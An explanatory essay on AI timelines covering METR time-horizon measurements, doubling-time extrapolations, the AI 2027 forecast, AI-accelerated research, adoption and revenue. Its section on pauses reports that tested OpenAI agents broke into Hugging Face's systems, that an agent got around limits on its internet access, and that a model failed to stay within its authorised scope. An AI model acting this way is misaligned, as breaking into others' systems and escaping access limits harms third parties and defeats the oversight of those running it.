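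When FrontierMath's first problems came out in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest would resist AI "for several years at least". The Tier 4 problems are harder than those, but they resisted AI for only fourteen months. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI found errors in many of the problems and replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43.

### Which tasks came early

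AI succeeded sooner than forecasters expected mostly on closed tasks with quick, automatic scoring, and later than expected mostly on tasks that were open-ended, physical or dangerous if done badly. A plausible reason is that feedback is easier to get on the first kind of task. A developer can have a system attempt a million mathematics problems, check the answers by computer and train it on the ones it got right. A self-driving car encounters a stopped school bus only occasionally, and a hospital may not learn for years that a tumour was missed on a scan. Simon's 1960 list of jobs that people would keep, which included work on rough ground and face-to-face services, has proved far more accurate than the dates he predicted.

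The two lists also cover different stages, which exaggerates the contrast between them. A benchmark score is a demonstration, whereas the forecasts about taxis and radiologists concerned delivery and diffusion. Self-driving cars had also reached the demonstration stage early, since one had crossed a desert ten years before Ford made its promise.

Several cases don't fit the pattern. Chess is as closed and as easy to score as any task, but it took thirty years longer than Simon and Newell expected. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer of the 1950s could, so quick scoring helped little until hardware improved. Angry Birds shows a score on the screen, yet two sets of expert forecasts about it proved too early. Few researchers have worked on the game, and no company's future depends on it.

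AI does not always master physical tasks later than expected. In 2023, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich beat three champion pilots in real races. It had learned mostly in simulation, where it could crash thousands of times without damage.

The biggest exception is ChatGPT. Answering questions that have no definite answer is about as open as a task can be, and no computer could score the answers automatically. The 2022 experts expected this to take ten years, but it took three months. Language models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which nobody had to score.

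Chatbots could also be released with an error rate that would have kept driverless taxis off the road, because their mistakes did less harm. A student can ignore a bad answer and ask again, so a chatbot that was often wrong could still reach millions of people within weeks.

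## What short AI timelines rest on besides possibility

In 2026, most forecasters who expected AGI within a few years took its possibility for granted and gave other reasons for expecting it soon. Few argued that it must come soon because physics allows it. The table sorts these forecasters' arguments by what each adds to the simple model in which the wait is the remaining work W divided by the yearly effort r.

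| Kind of argument | Typical claim | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Brains are physical, so machines can in principle match them | W is finite |
| Measured trend | The length of software task that AI can do doubles every few months | A pace, on one scale |
| Resources committed | Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year | r is large |
| AI speeding up AI research | AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors | r will grow |

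HunterJay's 2024 essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* used all four. It based its predictions for the next two years on the trends, giving AI a better than 80% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026 and expecting a score of 85% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI by the end of 2025. AI systems achieved both by those dates.

One argument for short timelines rests on resources. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Sarma and colleagues treat such investment as real evidence because investors lose money if they are wrong. But a large r doesn't give a date unless we also know W. The National Ignition Facility, for example, had its lasers and funding for more than thirteen years before it reached ignition.

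Spending also can't keep growing at this rate. Three more years of 77% growth would bring those four companies' spending to about $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the American economy. If AGI has not arrived by the time spending stops growing, progress will probably slow, so the argument favours AGI arriving in the next few years over the 2030s.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters rely most on a trend measured by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling the trend "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

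A **time horizon** is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times, and METR scores the results automatically.
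3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, not how long a system works alone. AI systems usually finish much faster. The system also can't do half of everything a person does in two hours. The tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company, so METR compares the human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer.

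| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from a table METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks can affect the estimates more. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR revised its set of tasks.

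To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. For example, a line through just Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, released 273 days later) gives log₂(320/60) ≈ 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days.

Estimates of how fast AI is improving depend on the starting year of the trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold at the 196-day rate and 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

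*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, puts current growth at about tenfold a year but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies can't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its successes, once it is a large part of their budgets. The post still gives a median of three years to AGI.

Part of the recent speed may come from measuring AI progress by task length. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes progress in 2024 look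 faster than it was. But the easy stretch can't explain the later growth, when the horizon rose from one hour to about twelve in less than a year, doubling roughly every three months.

### Why figures above 16 hours are unreliable

A curve like METR's is reliable only if the test includes tasks that the system fails. If the system succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and chance differences in a few results can change the estimate a lot. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

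On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

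### From 16 hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to double

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 times

If the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, they would complete half of month-long tasks by spring 2027, about 13.5 months after March 2026. If it doubles every seven months, they would take about 24 months to get there, until early 2028.

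This result depends mainly on the assumption that the doubling time stays constant up to tasks ten times longer than any METR could reliably measure. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours, the dates move by one doubling, which is four or seven months. But if the doubling time lengthens, as it would if spending slowed, the dates could move by years.

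People who expected the trend to slow have mostly been wrong so far. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. A paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on in September, includes some tentative extrapolations that go further, with AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

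### The AI Futures Project

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In their scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027, takes over AI research during that year and becomes superintelligent by year's end. They presented this as a plausible fast scenario, and several of them gave later median dates.

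The forecast starts from METR's trend and adds two accelerations. AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and each doubling of the horizon may take less time than the one before. The second idea has a striking consequence. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, then even infinitely many doublings take only

4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Kokotajlo and his colleagues defend this by arguing that a system able to do a year-long project has most of the skills for a ten-year one. METR tested a similar curve on models released up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better. Growth has been faster since then, which is some evidence for acceleration, but it isn't enough to establish it because it comes from a few models measured near the limit of the test.

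At the end of 2025, the project shifted its forecast dates several years later. In April 2026 it reversed part of that shift, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. None of these revisions came from a changed view of whether AGI is possible.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does more of the research, r grows without anyone hiring more researchers. Most of the evidence for this comes from companies that want customers and investors to believe in their systems.

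| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research work that Claude "leads", under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete alone | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | OpenAI |
| Research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete alone | 13% in March 2026, 35% in October | OpenAI |
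| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Anthropic staff, asked by METR |
| Speed of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's scores |

OpenAI's figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, and vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. As the agents improved, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave them.

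METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research, published on 5 November, is the closest thing to an outside check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

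A twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress can both be real. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. Experiments that need weeks of computing time would belong to the unchanged half. But the twelvefold figure rests on informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of this. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had in fact slowed them by 19%. The tools have improved enormously since, though there is little reason to think that people's ability to judge them has.

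The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. The writer and investor Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to account for much of it. OpenAI's version of the index shows a much smaller change, with scores rising 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

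According to The Indian Express, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concludes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI may be able to improve itself without people in less than a year. METR's finding is another form of "nothing rules it out", but an 11-week search that finds no obstacle is much better evidence than the absence of a physical law against it, because the searchers looked where obstacles were likely to be. However, Anthropic had METR's analysis of the bottlenecks redacted, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it was.

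Doubling r halves the wait only if W stays the same. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find, and one year of scores from one company is too little evidence to show that it does.

### Naam's objection

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters have extrapolated the wrong quantity. He estimates that on the work researchers give to AI inside the companies, systems are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that this task length grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than the forecasts implied.

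Some of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's testers are new to each task, while an OpenAI researcher estimates how long it would take someone who knows the code. Naam allows up to a tenfold difference for this, which still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. He had already raised OpenAI's number to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

OpenAI's figures support both sides, depending on the reliability one asks for. Take the middle of each range of task lengths, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw a curve of METR's type through the two success rates:

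| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | About 19 months |

These numbers are rough because there are only two points for each month, but they suggest that the agents got much better at long tasks while still failing a good share of short ones. The 50% line shows a trend close to METR's, while the 80% line moves very little.

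Another test from November supports Naam. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of capabilities.

### From capability to delivery

Reliability matters more when nobody checks the work. An AI system that gets each task right 80% of the time finishes ten in a row without a mistake only about 11% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and, on the chart Naam uses, an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 99% only for tasks under about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, so the 10-minute figure only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks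 as the required reliability rises.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the slow process of changing organisations to use those products. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until their owners rebuilt them around the new source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that hospitals adopted widely before researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

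Adoption figures for 2026 mostly fit this view. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau data that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of the firms surveyed reported any effect on profits, about the same as a year earlier.

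Software should be the easiest case, because AI is good at writing it and new programs cost almost nothing to distribute. MIT Sloan reported in September that the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users.

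Defenders of short timelines have a good answer to part of this objection. AI companies can use their own systems first, so AI can speed up AI research long before an insurance company reorganises its offices. A system that could do everything a remote employee does might also require much less reorganisation than electric motors required of factories. On this view, slow adoption now shows mainly that current systems fall short of AGI, which few people dispute.

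### Pauses and a shelved release

Chalmers made his argument conditional on nobody preventing AI, and in 2026 AI developers sometimes stopped some of their own work. In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

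In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed.

These interruptions probably delayed progress by weeks or months. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of the next version to 17 November, seven weeks after news of the shelved release. At four months per doubling, a two-month stop delays the trend by half a doubling. A lasting slowdown would cause a much longer delay, and some company leaders want one. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist,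 Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily. Dario Amodei made a similar call, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not support it. A slowdown would delay AGI much less if some developers ignored it.

### Revenue

The strongest evidence against slow delivery is how much customers pay for AI, since they wouldn't spend such sums on demonstrations. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annual rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Few products have grown so fast at this size.

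Together the two companies have revenue equal to about 1% of what American employers pay in wages and salaries. Even if that revenue tripled every year, it would take a little over four years to match those wages and salaries. The comparison is crude, since AI could do a lot of work very cheaply. Revenue shows that people find current systems useful, but a system can be extremely useful while people still choose its tasks and correct its mistakes.

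### What to look for by 2028

Several of these disagreements should produce different results within two years.

| Observation by late 2028 | If short timelines are right | If progress is slower |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long software tasks, with human times that someone has measured | AI completes at least half | AI stalls at tasks of several days |
| Real research tasks that AI does with 80% reliability | About 7 hours, if the 16-minute figure doubles every five months | About 40 minutes, if it grows as it did from March to October 2026 |
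| Sources of key research ideas | Mostly AI | Mostly people |
| Speed of progress on capability indexes | Keeps rising, even without faster growth in spending | Levels off or falls as spending slows |
| Software releases and downloads | Rise in step with the amount of code | Continue to lag far behind it |

OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was already leading 26% of such work in August, so the company might soon announce that it has passed the halfway mark. That announcement would be much more convincing if outsiders had done the scoring and could publish everything they found.

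Slow growth in software releases would be only weak evidence against AGI by 2030, because AI could transform research inside a few companies before it changed much elsewhere. The 80% figure for real research tasks is a better test, because an AI system that still needs a person to check most of an hour's work can't run a laboratory by itself.
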